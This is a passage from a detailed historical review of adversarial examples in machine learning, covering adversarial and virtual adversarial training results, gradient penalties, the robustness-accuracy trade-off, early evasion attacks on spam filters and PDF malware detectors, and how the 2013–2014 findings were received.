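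Resistance to attack improved far more than accuracy on ordinary images. At ε = 0.25, the error rate on fast-gradient-sign examples fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. The new network misclassified 19.6 percent of the examples made for the original network, and the original misclassified 40.9 percent of those made for the new one. The new network's average confidence in its wrong answers was still high, at 81.4 percent.

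These figures come from tests with the same one-step attack used in training. Attacks with several steps still defeat such networks, so 17.9 percent is not an estimate of how often a determined attacker would succeed.

### Random noise as a control

To test whether any disturbance during training would have the same effect, Goodfellow and colleagues also trained networks on digits with random noise. They either added or subtracted ε at random for each pixel or drew each pixel's change uniformly from the range between −ε and ε. These networks misclassified 86.2 and 90.4 percent of the adversarial digits, respectively, about as many as a network trained without noise. Most of a random change cancels out in the network's weighted sums, and sometimes the noise even makes an image easier to classify. Adversarial training instead selects the rare noisy versions that are hard to classify.

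They listed noise among the methods that had failed to reproduce the benefits of adversarial training, but for the noisy networks they gave only the error on adversarial digits. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, filled this gap by measuring ordinary test error. They trained rectified-linear networks on MNIST, tuned each method separately and averaged ten runs:

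| Training method | Test error on ordinary digits |
|---|---|
| No added regularizer | 1.11% |
| Perturbations in random directions | 0.843% |
| Adversarial, limited by max norm | 0.788% |
| Adversarial, limited by L2 norm | 0.708% |
| Virtual adversarial | 0.637% |

Training with random perturbations achieved more than four fifths of the improvement that came from adversarial training with the max norm. The random perturbations were much larger, with an L2 norm of 5 to 15 in the settings tried, compared with 1 to 3 for the L2 adversarial ones. Training with noise may therefore considerably improve accuracy on ordinary digits while doing little against an attack. The direction of the perturbation clearly affects accuracy too, but on this evidence by less than the adversarial results alone would suggest.

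### Altering images or hidden layers

Goodfellow and colleagues usually got better results by altering only the image, contrary to the 2013 finding that adversarial examples for the hidden layers work best. They attributed this to hidden units with no upper limit on their output. If training adds a perturbation of fixed size to those outputs, the network can make the outputs so large that the perturbation hardly matters.

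To prevent this, they tried rotating the vector of hidden outputs slightly instead of adding to it. Networks trained successfully this way, but their ordinary accuracy improved less than with altered images. Their best results from altering hidden layers never involved altering the last one. Only a linear step and a softmax come after that layer, and a linear classifier cannot keep its output constant around each training example while giving different examples different labels.

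The networks of 2013 used sigmoid units, whose outputs stay between 0 and 1. This limit could explain why altering hidden layers worked for Szegedy and colleagues, but it does not explain why altering images failed, because Nøkland trained networks with the same kind of unit on altered images alone and reduced the error. With two layers of 800 units, he reached 1.00 percent, against a published 1.60 percent for ordinary training. The type of example is the more likely reason for the failure. L-BFGS searches for the smallest change that crosses the boundary, so a slight adjustment of the weights may correct the mistake, and examples kept in a pool go out of date as the network changes. Nøkland's changes had a fixed size of 0.08 per pixel, and he computed them afresh for each batch. Nobody compared both kinds of example on the same sigmoid network, which would settle the matter.

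### Virtual adversarial training

Adversarial training needs the correct label in order to calculate the loss. Miyato and colleagues removed this requirement by asking how much a perturbation changes the network's own prediction. If p_k(x) is the probability of class k for image x, they measured the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(r) = Σ p_k(x) ln(p_k(x) / p_k(x + r))

The sum runs over all classes, and D is zero only if the predicted probabilities stay the same. In the three-pixel example from the beginning, the perturbation lowered the probability of class A from 0.88 to 0.73 and raised that of class B from 0.12 to 0.27. This gives a divergence of about 0.07, whichever class is correct.

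The virtual adversarial perturbation is the r that makes D(r) largest among those with an L2 norm of at most ε. Training then minimizes

average of J(x) over labelled images + λ × average of the largest D(r) over all images

Miyato and colleagues used λ = 1 throughout. They could not find r with an ordinary gradient step, because D has its minimum at r = 0 and its gradient there is zero. They used the curvature instead:

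1. Pick a random direction and move a tiny distance along it.
2. Compute the gradient of D at that point. It leans towards the directions in which D curves upward most steeply.
3. Use this gradient as the new direction. More repetitions would bring it closer to the direction of greatest curvature, but one was enough in practice.
4. Extend the result to length ε.

The whole calculation takes at most three forward and three backward passes through the network. Miyato and colleagues treated r as fixed when they updated the weights, even though r depends on those weights, because this gave better accuracy.

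Virtual adversarial training had the lowest error in the table above, 0.637 percent, when all the labels were available. Its main advantage is that it can also use unlabelled images. Training discourages abrupt changes in the prediction around each unlabelled image, which helps keep decision boundaries out of regions where images are common. The next table shows test errors when only a few digits were labelled and tens of thousands were not. The ordinary network used only the labelled digits. The ladder network, the strongest competitor at the time, learns to remove noise from its own layers.

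| Labelled training digits | Ordinary network | Virtual adversarial | Ladder network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21.98% | 2.33% | 1.06% |
| 1,000 | 7.25% | 1.36% | 0.84% |
| 3,000 | 4.32% | 1.25% | not reported |

The figure for 100 labels is slightly optimistic, because Miyato and colleagues chose their settings using a separate validation set of 1,000 labelled digits. Their method also worked on harder images, reducing the error from 43.21 to 24.63 percent with 1,000 labelled photographs of house numbers from the SVHN collection. The best earlier method in their comparison had an error of 36.02 percent. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) later added a term that rewards confident predictions and reported the best results of the time for learning from few labels on SVHN and CIFAR-10. Using adversarial directions to improve ordinary accuracy was most successful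 in this setting, where labels were scarce.

### Penalties on the input gradient

Several papers from 2015 put adversarial training into a common mathematical form. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, took it from robust optimization, a field that looks for solutions that still work well when the data are slightly wrong. The network should minimize its loss on the worst image within a certain distance of each training image:

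minimize over the weights: Σ max J(x + r), where ‖r‖ ≤ ε

Finding the worst image exactly is too hard for a deep network. Both Shaham and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues therefore treated the loss as linear near x, as the fast gradient sign method does. The worst case is then easy to calculate, and its effect is to add a penalty on the gradient g:

- With a limit on the max norm, every pixel changes by ε and the loss rises by ε‖g‖₁, the sum of the absolute gradient values times ε.
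- With a limit on the L2 norm, the image moves along g and the loss rises by ε‖g‖₂.
- With a limit on the sum of the absolute changes, the whole change goes to the pixel with the largest gradient, and the loss rises by ε times the size of that gradient value.

Shaham and colleagues used the last of these to make adversarial digits in which only one pixel had changed.

In logistic regression, the gradient penalty approximates the exact increase in loss. For the image (0.6, 0.7) with the correct label "light", the penalty gives an estimate of 0.019, while the actual increase is 0.027. The approximation gets worse as ε grows, so training on altered images and penalizing the gradient are equivalent only for small changes.

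Most of the early methods fit this pattern:

| Method | Approximate addition to the ordinary loss |
|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues, with α = 0.5 | ½ε‖g‖₁ |
| Nøkland | ε‖g‖₁ |
| Lyu and colleagues, main version | ε‖g‖₂ |
| Shaham and colleagues | any of the three penalties above |
| Miyato and colleagues | half the largest value of Σ p_k (r·∇ln p_k)² for r of length ε |
| Gu and Rigazio | the size of the gradients between neighbouring layers |

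Virtual adversarial training also penalizes gradients with respect to the image, but it uses the gradients of all the log-probabilities, weighted by the network's own prediction. Gu and Rigazio wanted to penalize the gradient of the network's outputs with respect to the image, but this required too much computation, so they penalized the gradient of each layer separately.

*Learning with a Strong Adversary* (2015) also trains against a worst-case perturbation and proposes a way to find stronger ones. *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* (2016) treats that method and virtual adversarial training as forms of gradient penalty, and gives an efficient way to calculate the penalty directly. This is difficult because training needs the gradient of the penalty with respect to the weights, and the penalty is itself computed from a gradient. Lyu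 and colleagues avoided this double calculation by training on the altered images.

Most of these methods reduced the ordinary error on MNIST:

| Network | Without | With | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout | 0.94% | 0.78% | Lyu and colleagues |
| Convolutional maxout | 0.45% | 0.39% | Lyu and colleagues |
| Rectified linear, two layers of 800 units | 1.40% | 0.78% | Nøkland |
| Convolutional, rectified linear | 0.91% | 0.67% | Shaham and colleagues |

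Nøkland took the 1.40 percent figure from an earlier paper, so some of his improvement may come from other differences in training. Lyu and colleagues concluded that the L2 penalty was consistently better than the fast gradient sign method. Their maxout result of 0.78 percent does not support this, because it matches the rounded average that Goodfellow and colleagues had reached with a larger network.

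The gains on CIFAR-10 were modest. Lyu and colleagues reduced the error of a small convolutional maxout network from 12.93 to 12.28 percent, and Shaham and colleagues reduced that of a larger network from 9.21 to 8.64 percent. Shaham and colleagues' retrained network also correctly classified 65 percent of a set of adversarial images that the original network had all misclassified. They had made those images for the original network, so this result measures how often the same images also fool the retrained one. The retrained network was also harder to fool with new examples made for it, but they tested only the one-step attack.

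### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Gu and Rigazio found the first signs of a drawback while trying to make networks harder to fool. They began with a separate network that cleaned up each digit before classification. On existing adversarial digits, this cut the error rate of a network with 100 units per layer from 99.9 to 2.3 percent. But an attacker can treat the cleaner and the classifier as a single network and compute new perturbations for it. Fooling the combined network took an average distortion of only 0.049, compared with 0.084 for the classifier alone.

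They concluded that resistance had to come from training the whole network, which led them to the layer penalty. The penalty increased the distortion needed to fool all four of their networks, but three of them made more errors on ordinary digits. The convolutional network's error rose from 0.9 to 1.2 percent. Adding Gaussian noise to every layer during training was nearly as effective. In the network with 200 units per layer, noise raised the necessary distortion to 0.099, compared with 0.102 for the penalty, and both methods gave the same error on ordinary digits. Akhtar and Mian add that many stronger attacks appeared after this method.

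Nøkland also found that adversarial training could make ordinary accuracy worse. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the error of his convolutional network from 14.50 to 13.62 percent with one method of preparing the images, but raised it from 15.65 to 17.09 percent with a simpler method. Dropout showed the same pattern, so the cause was not specific to adversarial images.

The loss of accuracy on ordinary images became much clearer when researchers trained against stronger attacks. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used several gradient steps to make each training example and allowed every colour value to change by up to 8/255. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3 percent of ordinary images correctly, compared with 95.2 percent for the same design with ordinary training. Under a 20-step attack, the adversarially trained network's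 accuracy was 45.8 percent.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, showed that such a trade-off can be unavoidable. Suppose one input is +1 or −1 and matches the correct label 95 percent of the time. Another 100 inputs are mostly noise, with a standard deviation of 1, but each averages 0.3 in the direction of the correct label. Averaging these weak inputs gives the right answer 99.9 percent of the time. But if an attacker can change every input by 0.6, the average changes sign and the classifier is almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong input is right 95 percent of the time with or without the attack. Training the classifier to resist the attack therefore means giving up the weak inputs, which lowers its ordinary accuracy.

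Training on adversarial images can still improve ordinary accuracy when the perturbations and training sets are small, which fits many of the MNIST results of 2014 and 2015. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019), by Xie, Tan and colleagues, extended the benefit to ImageNet with a method called AdvProp. As in 2013, the aim was better accuracy on unaltered images. Many image networks rescale the numbers in each layer according to the average and spread of the current batch. Xie and colleagues suspected that mixing ordinary and altered images distorted these statistics, so they kept separate statistics for each kind and used only the ordinary set after training. This raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large network, by 0.7 percentage points.

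Resistance to adversarial images has improved slowly. RobustBench ranks classifiers using a fixed collection of attacks called AutoAttack, and its best-known test uses the same CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reported accuracy of about 74 percent under attack and 94 percent on ordinary images. MeanSparse, another method from 2024, raised accuracy under attack to about 75 percent. The competitive models in 2026 still relied on adversarial training.

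Bartoldson and colleagues also predicted that larger networks and more data could raise accuracy under attack to at most about 90 percent. From a small test, they estimated that human accuracy would level off near the same figure, because some of the altered images no longer clearly showed the original object.

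## Earlier and parallel attacks in machine-learning security

Spammers were rewording their messages to get past trained filters a decade before "Intriguing properties of neural networks", and some researchers were calculating how to do this with the least effort. Security researchers call this an evasion attack, in which someone alters an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. The early targets were spam filters and malware detectors, whose designers had to expect deliberate interference.

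### Cheap ways past a spam filter

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. Their filter, a naive Bayes classifier, gives each word a number, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail, and blocks a message when the total exceeds a threshold. Each change to the message has a cost for the spammer, who gains something if the message arrives. The spammer's best move is the lowest-cost set of changes that gets the message through, which Dalvi and colleagues called the minimum cost camouflage.

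Suppose a message is 4.5 above the threshold and the spammer can add words worth −2, −1.5, −1.2 and −0.5, all equally easy to add. The first three lower the total by 4.7, which is enough, and no two words would be enough. When some words are easier to add than others, the problem becomes much harder, but a program can still solve it to any desired precision.

The team tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each, it missed all 481. A filter designed to anticipate these changes missed only 93, but its designers had built the spammer's exact costs into it, and the simulated spammer did not adapt to the new filter. In a longer game, the two sides never reached a stable strategy. Words that the spammer used as camouflage became signs of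 spam, so the spammer dropped them, and they became useful as camouflage again.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that a real spammer does not know the filter's weights. Their attacker could only send test messages to an account behind the filter and see which ones arrived. The attacker started with a legitimate message that the filter accepted and made it more like the intended spam, removing one difference between them at a time or replacing two differences with one, as long as the filter still accepted the result. Lowd and Meek proved that against a linear filter that only checks which words are present, this method makes at most twice as many changes to the intended spam as the minimum needed.

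They tried it on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median solution changed 23 words for a naive Bayes filter and 10 for a maximum entropy filter. The attack took 261,000 and 119,000 test messages, respectively, which a mail provider might well notice. Using only the 1,000 most common words reduced the test messages to 25,000 and 10,000 but raised the number of changed words to 34 and 12. These figures exclude the 16 to 28 percent of runs in which the attacker never found a starting point.

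*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2012) extended the theory to any two-class classifier in which one class fills a convex region. Such a region can have a curved boundary, but not the irregular kind that a neural network can produce.

### A gradient attack on curved boundaries

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by two of its participants, write that the weakness of linear classifiers was well known before 2010. Many researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be safer, and a 2013 paper by Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov seemed to support that hope. They built a detector for malicious PDF files using a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, which scores a file by its similarity to stored training examples and so can have a curved decision boundary. Their most aggressive attack worked on only 0.025 percent of the malicious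 files. They had no rigorous explanation but suspected that the nonlinear transformation was too hard for an attacker to invert.

Biggio and Roli recall wondering what an attack designed for nonlinear classifiers would do. The attacker does not need to invert the transformation, because the gradient of the score shows which features to change and in which direction. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013), presented at the ECML PKDD machine-learning conference, developed this idea into an attack. Its co-authors included Šrndić and Laskov, whose earlier conjecture it helped to refute.

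The attack assumes a classifier with two classes and a score g(x), which is positive for inputs it labels malicious and negative for those it labels legitimate. Starting from a malicious sample x₀, the attacker solves

minimize g(x) subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

where d measures the effort of changing x₀ into x, and d_max is the most effort the attacker can afford. A sample that barely crosses the boundary would also evade detection, but Biggio and colleagues pointed out that the defender could catch it by adjusting the threshold slightly. They therefore used the whole allowance to make the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong answer.

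The method takes four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the score at the current sample and scale it to length 1.
2. Move the sample a fixed distance in the opposite direction.
3. If the sample is now more than d_max from the original, move it back to the edge of the permitted region.
4. Repeat until the score stops falling appreciably.

The stopping condition in the fourth step of the printed algorithm is backwards. The algorithm stops when the new score minus the old one is below a small positive number, which is true after any update that lowers the score, so a literal version would stop after one successful update.

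Biggio and colleagues considered attackers with two levels of knowledge. An attacker with perfect knowledge has the trained classifier and can compute its gradient. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the classifier's type and the features it uses, but has neither its weights nor its training data. This attacker collects similar data, labels them by querying the real classifier if possible, trains a substitute on them, and uses the substitute's gradient to attack the original.

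### Imitating legitimate samples

Following the gradient can lead to a place where the score hardly changes but is still positive. It can also lead far from any training data, where the substitute may be a poor guide to the real classifier. To reduce both risks, Biggio and colleagues added a term that rewards similarity to known legitimate samples x₁ to x_n:

minimize g(x) − (λ/n) Σ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h)

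They called this the mimicry term, after attacks that disguise malicious network traffic as normal traffic. The term favours moving the attack sample closer to each legitimate sample, with an effect that weakens with distance at a rate set by h. The constant λ sets the overall strength. For PDF files, they used λ = 500, h = 10 and the 50 nearest legitimate files. With these values, moving one keyword closer to a legitimate file 10 keywords away improves the total by about 0.4, compared with less than 0.01 for a file 50 keywords away.

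The pull lengthens the route when the plain gradient would have worked. It helps when the plain gradient would have stalled.

### Digits and PDF files

The first demonstration used MNIST. Biggio and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine on 100 digits to separate 3s from 7s, then altered a 3 until the classifier labelled it a 7. They kept every pixel between 0 and 1 and limited the sum of all changes to 5,000 grey levels. A change that used the whole limit would have an L2 norm between 0.7, if spread evenly at about 6 levels per pixel, and about 4.4, if concentrated in about 20 pixels that went from black to white. The average perturbation that Szegedy's team needed against its weakly penalized linear classifier had a norm of 1.7, which is within this range.

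Without the mimicry term, the altered 3 looked only slightly like a 7, but the classifier reliably labelled it a 7. With λ = 10, the altered image was a visible mixture of the two digits. The first version is an adversarial example in the sense used for images, although Biggio and colleagues did not claim that a viewer would miss the change. They called the experiment a toy example, used it to illustrate the attack, and did not report how often the attack worked.

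Biggio and Roli later described these as the first adversarial examples on MNIST "against nonlinear learning algorithms". But the 2013 paper specifies a linear kernel. *AdversariaLib* (2016), which describes software that reproduces the example, also specifies a linear classifier. The 2013 paper's evidence on nonlinear classifiers comes from PDF files.

For that experiment, the team collected 500 malicious and 500 legitimate files and split them at random into equal training and test sets five times. The classifiers received counts of about 100 keywords that describe the objects in a file. Objects are easy to add to a PDF, but removing one can break the file, so the attacker could only add keywords, up to 50 in total. Because counts are whole numbers, the attack chose the permitted change that best matched the gradient. The team set each classifier to flag 0.5 percent of legitimate files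 and measured how many malicious files it missed.

| Classifier | Plain gradient attack, perfect knowledge | Effect of the mimicry term |
|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | Almost always evaded after 5 to 10 added keywords | Evasion became less frequent |
| Support vector machine with RBF kernel | Evaded, but somewhat harder than the linear one | Evasion became much more frequent in some settings |
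| Neural network with one hidden layer | Much harder to evade | Evasion became much more frequent |

Against the linear classifier, the attack repeatedly added the keyword with the most favourable weight, usually /Linearized, which occurs mainly in legitimate files. A person inspecting the file's code might find the repetition odd, but the classifier used only keyword counts.

The neural networks' resistance may owe much to how the attack measured progress. Their last unit was a sigmoid, g = 1/(1 + e^(−h)), where h is here the weighted sum entering that unit. The gradient of g is g(1 − g) times the gradient of h. This factor is 0.25 at the boundary, where h = 0, but only 0.000045 at h = 10. Scaling the gradient to length 1 keeps the steps from shrinking, but each step still lowers g so little that the attack stops. Lowering h instead would lead to the same label without this flattening. That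 change might not have been enough, because the hidden units were also sigmoids and could still have caused flat regions. Biggio and colleagues attributed the resistance to flat regions, and their success with the mimicry term supports that explanation.

The detectors were hardly any safer when the attacker had limited knowledge. The team trained each substitute on only 100 files, a fifth as many as the real classifier had, yet without mimicry the attack succeeded only slightly less often than with perfect knowledge. Those 100 files came from the test set, which also supplied the malicious files for the attack, so some attacked files may have helped train the substitute and made the test a little too easy. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, nonetheless credits the early gradient attacks with first showing that nonlinear malware detectors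 can be evaded.

### An attack on a working detector

Biggio's team computed altered keyword counts and thought it would be straightforward to build PDF files to match. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov (2014) altered real files and submitted them to PDFrate, a public online service that estimated how likely a file was to be malicious. PDFrate used a random forest of 1,000 decision trees that vote on each file. A random forest has no useful gradient, so a gradient attack on it needs a substitute model.

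PDFrate used 202 features, 135 of which its creators had described publicly. Many of the features depended on each other. A longer author name, for example, increased the file size, which affected features that recorded the relative position of objects in the file. But PDFrate searched a file's raw bytes without properly parsing them, so Šrndić and Laskov could insert dummy content that PDF viewers ignored but PDFrate counted, without breaking the malicious code.

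In 2014, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested two types of attack on PDFrate, a system that detects malicious PDF files. One copied the feature values of a legitimate file as closely as possible, and the other trained a substitute classifier and attacked that. The attacker could freely change only a sixth of the features and increase another sixth, but the scores of 100 malicious files still fell from almost 100 percent to a median of about 33 percent. When the attacker also knew the type of classifier and had its training data, the median fell to about 28 percent. If the score is the share of trees voting "malicious", more than half of the altered files would have passed a simple majority vote.

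PDFrate's creators had proposed defending it by adding examples of an expected attack to the training data. Šrndić and Laskov reproduced this defence and found that it worked only when the actual attack matched the expected one exactly. Otherwise, detection accuracy fell below 10 percent.

### The two attacks of 2013 compared

The gradient attack on PDF detectors and the search for altered images differ less in their mathematics than in their purpose:

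| | Biggio and colleagues | Szegedy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The most confident wrong answer | The smallest change that gives the wrong label |
| Constraint | A limit on the total change; features stay in their valid range; PDF keywords can only be added | The model must give the chosen label; pixels stay between 0 and 1 |
| Target | The other of two classes | Any chosen wrong label, such as "ostrich" |
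| Data | MNIST 3s and 7s, PDF keyword counts | MNIST digits, ImageNet photographs, car pictures |
| Models | Support vector machines, networks with one hidden layer | Linear classifiers and neural networks, including AlexNet and QuocNet |
| Method | Gradient descent | Box-constrained L-BFGS |
| A successful change | The attacker can make it, and it defeats the detector | A viewer hardly notices it, and the label is wrong |

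For a given classifier and measure of distance, the two attacks solve closely related optimization problems but stop at different points. Szegedy and colleagues minimized c|r| + loss. Let r* be the perturbation that minimizes this total for some value of c. No valid perturbation of the same length or shorter can have a lower loss, because its total would then be lower too. With two classes, a lower loss for the wrong label means a lower score for the correct one, so r* also solves the security team's problem with d_max equal to |r*|.

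The earlier two-pixel classifier, with the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 1, shows why this matters. For the image (0.6, 0.7), the search for the smallest change stops at a distance of 0.72, where the score is just below zero. An attacker who can change the image by a distance of up to 0.8 lowers the score to −0.4. If the defender then lowers the threshold from 0 to −0.2, only the first altered image gets its correct label back.

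Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimal. They accept that minimal changes are useful for measuring how sensitive a model is. To judge its security, they recommend limiting the size of the change, finding the most confident error within that limit, and plotting the error rate as the limit increases. Results from 2013 support this advice, since enlarged perturbations fooled other networks far more often than minimal ones did.

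The minimum cost camouflage of 2004 is the lowest-cost message that the filter accepts, so its form is closer to the search for the smallest change to an image than the security team's 2013 attack is. The two fields differed mainly in what the cost represented. Work on spam and malware counted the attacker's effort or the damage to the message, while work on photographs used a rough measure of what a viewer would see.

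Both 2013 teams also tested whether attacks made on one model worked on another. The security team trained its substitute on different data from the target's, so its limited-knowledge test was an early case of cross-training-set generalization. But the substitute was the same type of classifier as the target, and the team trained it to reproduce the target's predicted labels. (Using the true labels gave similar results, because the targets made very few errors.) Szegedy and colleagues tested neural networks that had not been trained to reproduce each other's outputs, including some with different architectures. Transfer was therefore more surprising in their experiment, and it was also much weaker at minimum distortion.

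Both teams suggested adding the altered examples to the training data as a remedy, and both used the term "blind spots". Biggio and colleagues used it for regions with few training samples that a classifier nevertheless labels legitimate, and proposed penalizing these regions during training. They expected better security to bring more false alarms.

### Who was first?

Biggio and Roli argue that many later papers wrongly date adversarial machine learning to 2014, the year the work on deep networks appeared at a conference. They start the field's history with the 2004 paper on spam and mention even earlier work in which researchers fooled fingerprint readers with artificial fingers. By 2007 the field had its own workshop at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Their case that the field is older is strong, although they have a stake in the answer.

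Goodfellow, who had a stake in the other side of the dispute, lists the work in much the same order. His 2016 lecture slides give a short timeline: the 2004 attack fooled a spam filter, the security team of 2013 fooled neural networks, Szegedy's team fooled ImageNet classifiers "imperceptibly", and his own 2014 paper provided an attack that needed little computation. He repeats the list in *Adversarial Machine Learning for Security and Privacy* (2017), noting that the talk is about concepts, "not the history or the inventors". The two sides agree on the order of publication, so their disagreement is mostly about what counts as the beginning.

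Which group came first depends on the result in question. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues computed the changes that defeat a trained classifier with the least effort by the attacker. Before 2013, Lowd and Meek also showed how to find changes that take nearly as little effort without seeing the classifier's weights. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues published the first gradient attack on nonlinear classifiers in this line of work. Their paper showed an altered MNIST digit months before Szegedy and colleagues posted theirs that December. Szegedy and colleagues were the first of these groups to defeat the best image classifiers with changes too small to notice, and to find that independently trained networks shared some of the errors.

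The order of discovery is less certain than the order of publication. Szegedy found the effect in 2011 or 2012, according to his recollection and Goodfellow's e-mail record, before the security team's paper appeared. That team could not have built on his finding, which was still unpublished. Biggio and Roli describe the discoveries as parallel work that "started from different premises". Their team wanted to evade detectors, while Szegedy's wanted to understand what deep networks had learned.

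This explains why the two fields began this work independently, but they also remained separate for some time afterwards. When Szegedy and colleagues looked for a related technique, they chose hard-negative mining, from their own field of computer vision. The security team's paper did not appear as a preprint until August 2017, nearly four years after the conference, which may have made the work less visible to deep-learning researchers. Biggio and Roli complain that those researchers later reinvented several of its methods, including attacks through a substitute model and repeated gradient steps with a limit on the total change.

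## How the results were received, 2014 and 2015

The programming website I Programmer wrote about the paper on 27 May 2014, five months after it went online. The same day, a summary titled *The Flaw Lurking In Every Deep Neural Net* went up on Slashdot, a forum where readers submit and discuss technology news. Its submitter, mikejuk (2014), called one of the findings "frankly astonishing" and asked what would happen if a self-driving car mistook a pedestrian for a clear road.

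### A flaw in every network?

The headline claimed more than the experiments had shown. Szegedy and colleagues had written about "all the networks we studied", which were about a dozen models, all trained on images and some of them linear. None of the models controlled a car, and the most relevant result was the QuocNet detector's failure to recognize pictures of cars. But later evidence supported the word "every" in the headline. Goodfellow wrote in 2015 that his team had made adversarial examples for every model it had tested, including nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give an image the label of the most similar training image.

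The Slashdot summary also repeated the paper's overstated claim that a large fraction of the altered images fooled networks trained on different data.

In June 2014 Ran Bi, a master's student in data science at New York University, covered the paper in *Does Deep Learning Have Deep Flaws?* for the data-science news site KDnuggets. She wrote that the researchers had found the flaw in "almost every deep neural network" and wondered whether the human brain had it too. The paper's first finding was that single units are no more meaningful than random combinations of units, but she misread it to mean that networks can correctly classify randomly distorted images.

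Bi knew that adversarial images almost never turn up in a test set, but she pointed out that they can still occur and asked readers to imagine such blind spots in criminal detection, security devices and banking. She did not separate accidents from attacks, though a smudge that happens to make a cheque adversarial poses little risk to a bank compared with a customer who alters one on purpose. Patrick Durusau, who wrote a blog on organizing information, was already thinking of deliberate misuse that October. Durusau (2014), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks [Gaming Neural Networks]*, reposted the abstract and added "Gaming Neural Networks" to the paper's title.

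### The argument on Slashdot

Many commenters on mikejuk's summary took the results more calmly than mikejuk had. A popular view was that video would solve the problem. They argued that someone who mistakes a paper bag for a dog gets a slightly different view a few milliseconds later and corrects the error, and that a car with a camera could do the same because misleading frames are rare. Others added that human eyes never stop moving, so even a still picture reaches the brain as a series of different images.

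A changing view may well correct accidental errors, but it is less reassuring when someone has chosen the image, because it helps only if an altered image stops fooling the network when the view changes a little. Many adversarial images kept their wrong label in Tabacof and Valle's noise tests, and Goodfellow listed averaging over several glimpses of an image among the defences his team had tried without success. A moving camera changes the picture more than either of these tests did, but in 2017 *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, by Anish Athalye and colleagues, described a 3D-printed toy turtle that an ImageNet classifier labelled a rifle from most angles.

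A commenter called dinfinity was not surprised by the errors because the networks were less than 100 percent accurate, and said it would be "really weird" if a perfect classifier had them. But the attack had worked on training images that the networks with two hidden layers classified without error. Dinfinity also thought the best part of the paper might be the new supply of training images.

Another commenter, radtea, was at most "slightly" surprised. He wrote that non-linear classifiers behave non-linearly, and that people who worked with neural networks had long suspected something like this. This explanation has not lasted, because linear classifiers fail in the same way. He then asked a much better question, which was how large the blind spots were and how densely they were scattered, since a program could smooth over small, isolated ones by requiring similar images to have the same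 label. Such smoothing would not remove the long unbroken stretches of errors that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy found seven months later.

Some readers in the thread discussed what people would accept from a machine. One, called ponos, noted that people must pass tests before they may drive or perform brain surgery. He thought an occasional error was tolerable, but nobody would expect a driver in normal conditions to recognize one child and mistake a similar-looking child for a washing machine. Developers would therefore have to prove that such failures were negligible. Someone replied that people are also in error, because they see two different images as the same. That doesn't excuse the network's error, because the task is to name the object in the picture, and the object has not changed.

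### A reading group at Carnegie Mellon

Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, presented the paper to a reading group on 13 November 2014. His *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks"* record how a group of statisticians reacted before there was a standard explanation of adversarial examples. He put them online only in August 2019, so they can hardly have influenced the public debate.

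Shalizi was sceptical about the first finding. He thought the belief in meaningful units and the paper's criticism of it had the same weakness, because people are very good at finding a common theme in unrelated things. He cited a 2009 experiment in which people saw random lists of words and came up with themes such as "related to motel service". Szegedy and colleagues had shown that the images that excite a random combination of units seem to have something in common. Shalizi asked how much meaning people would find in an equally large set of training images picked at random. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much of the common theme is in the network.

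On adversarial examples, his main suggestion was "be careful what you wish for". Training minimizes the average loss over n images:

(1/n) (J(x₁) + J(x₂) + … + J(x_n))

This average depends only on the network's output at n points. There are big gaps around each point, and the formula doesn't require the network to keep its label when an image moves a short way into a gap. He concluded that the network "is doing exactly what it's designed to do".

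He supported this by saying that ten million training images are far fewer than the dimension of the input space. That is incorrect, because an ImageNet photograph has only 150,528 values. The relevant number is how many images it would take to fill the space. Even if every pixel of an MNIST digit could only be black or white, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10²³⁶. Shalizi wondered whether networks just needed far more pictures, and how many a baby sees in its first year, but no realistic number would fill a space this large.

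The argument explains why training did not prevent adversarial examples, but not why they occur so close to the training images or why separately trained networks share some of them. If a network's behaviour in the gaps were arbitrary, random noise should have caused far more errors than it did.

Shalizi also doubted the proposed fix, training on adversarial examples, because it might just move them somewhere else. He was largely right about the early versions, which used one-step examples. Madry and colleagues later did better by training the network to classify correctly the hardest image they could find near each training image. This amounts to requiring the small-scale continuity that, according to Shalizi, nobody had required of networks before.

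David Choi, who was in the audience, asked whether the effect might be generic in spaces with very many dimensions, where most of the volume of any solid body is close to its surface. For a ball in n dimensions, the share of the volume in the outermost fraction δ of the radius is

1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ

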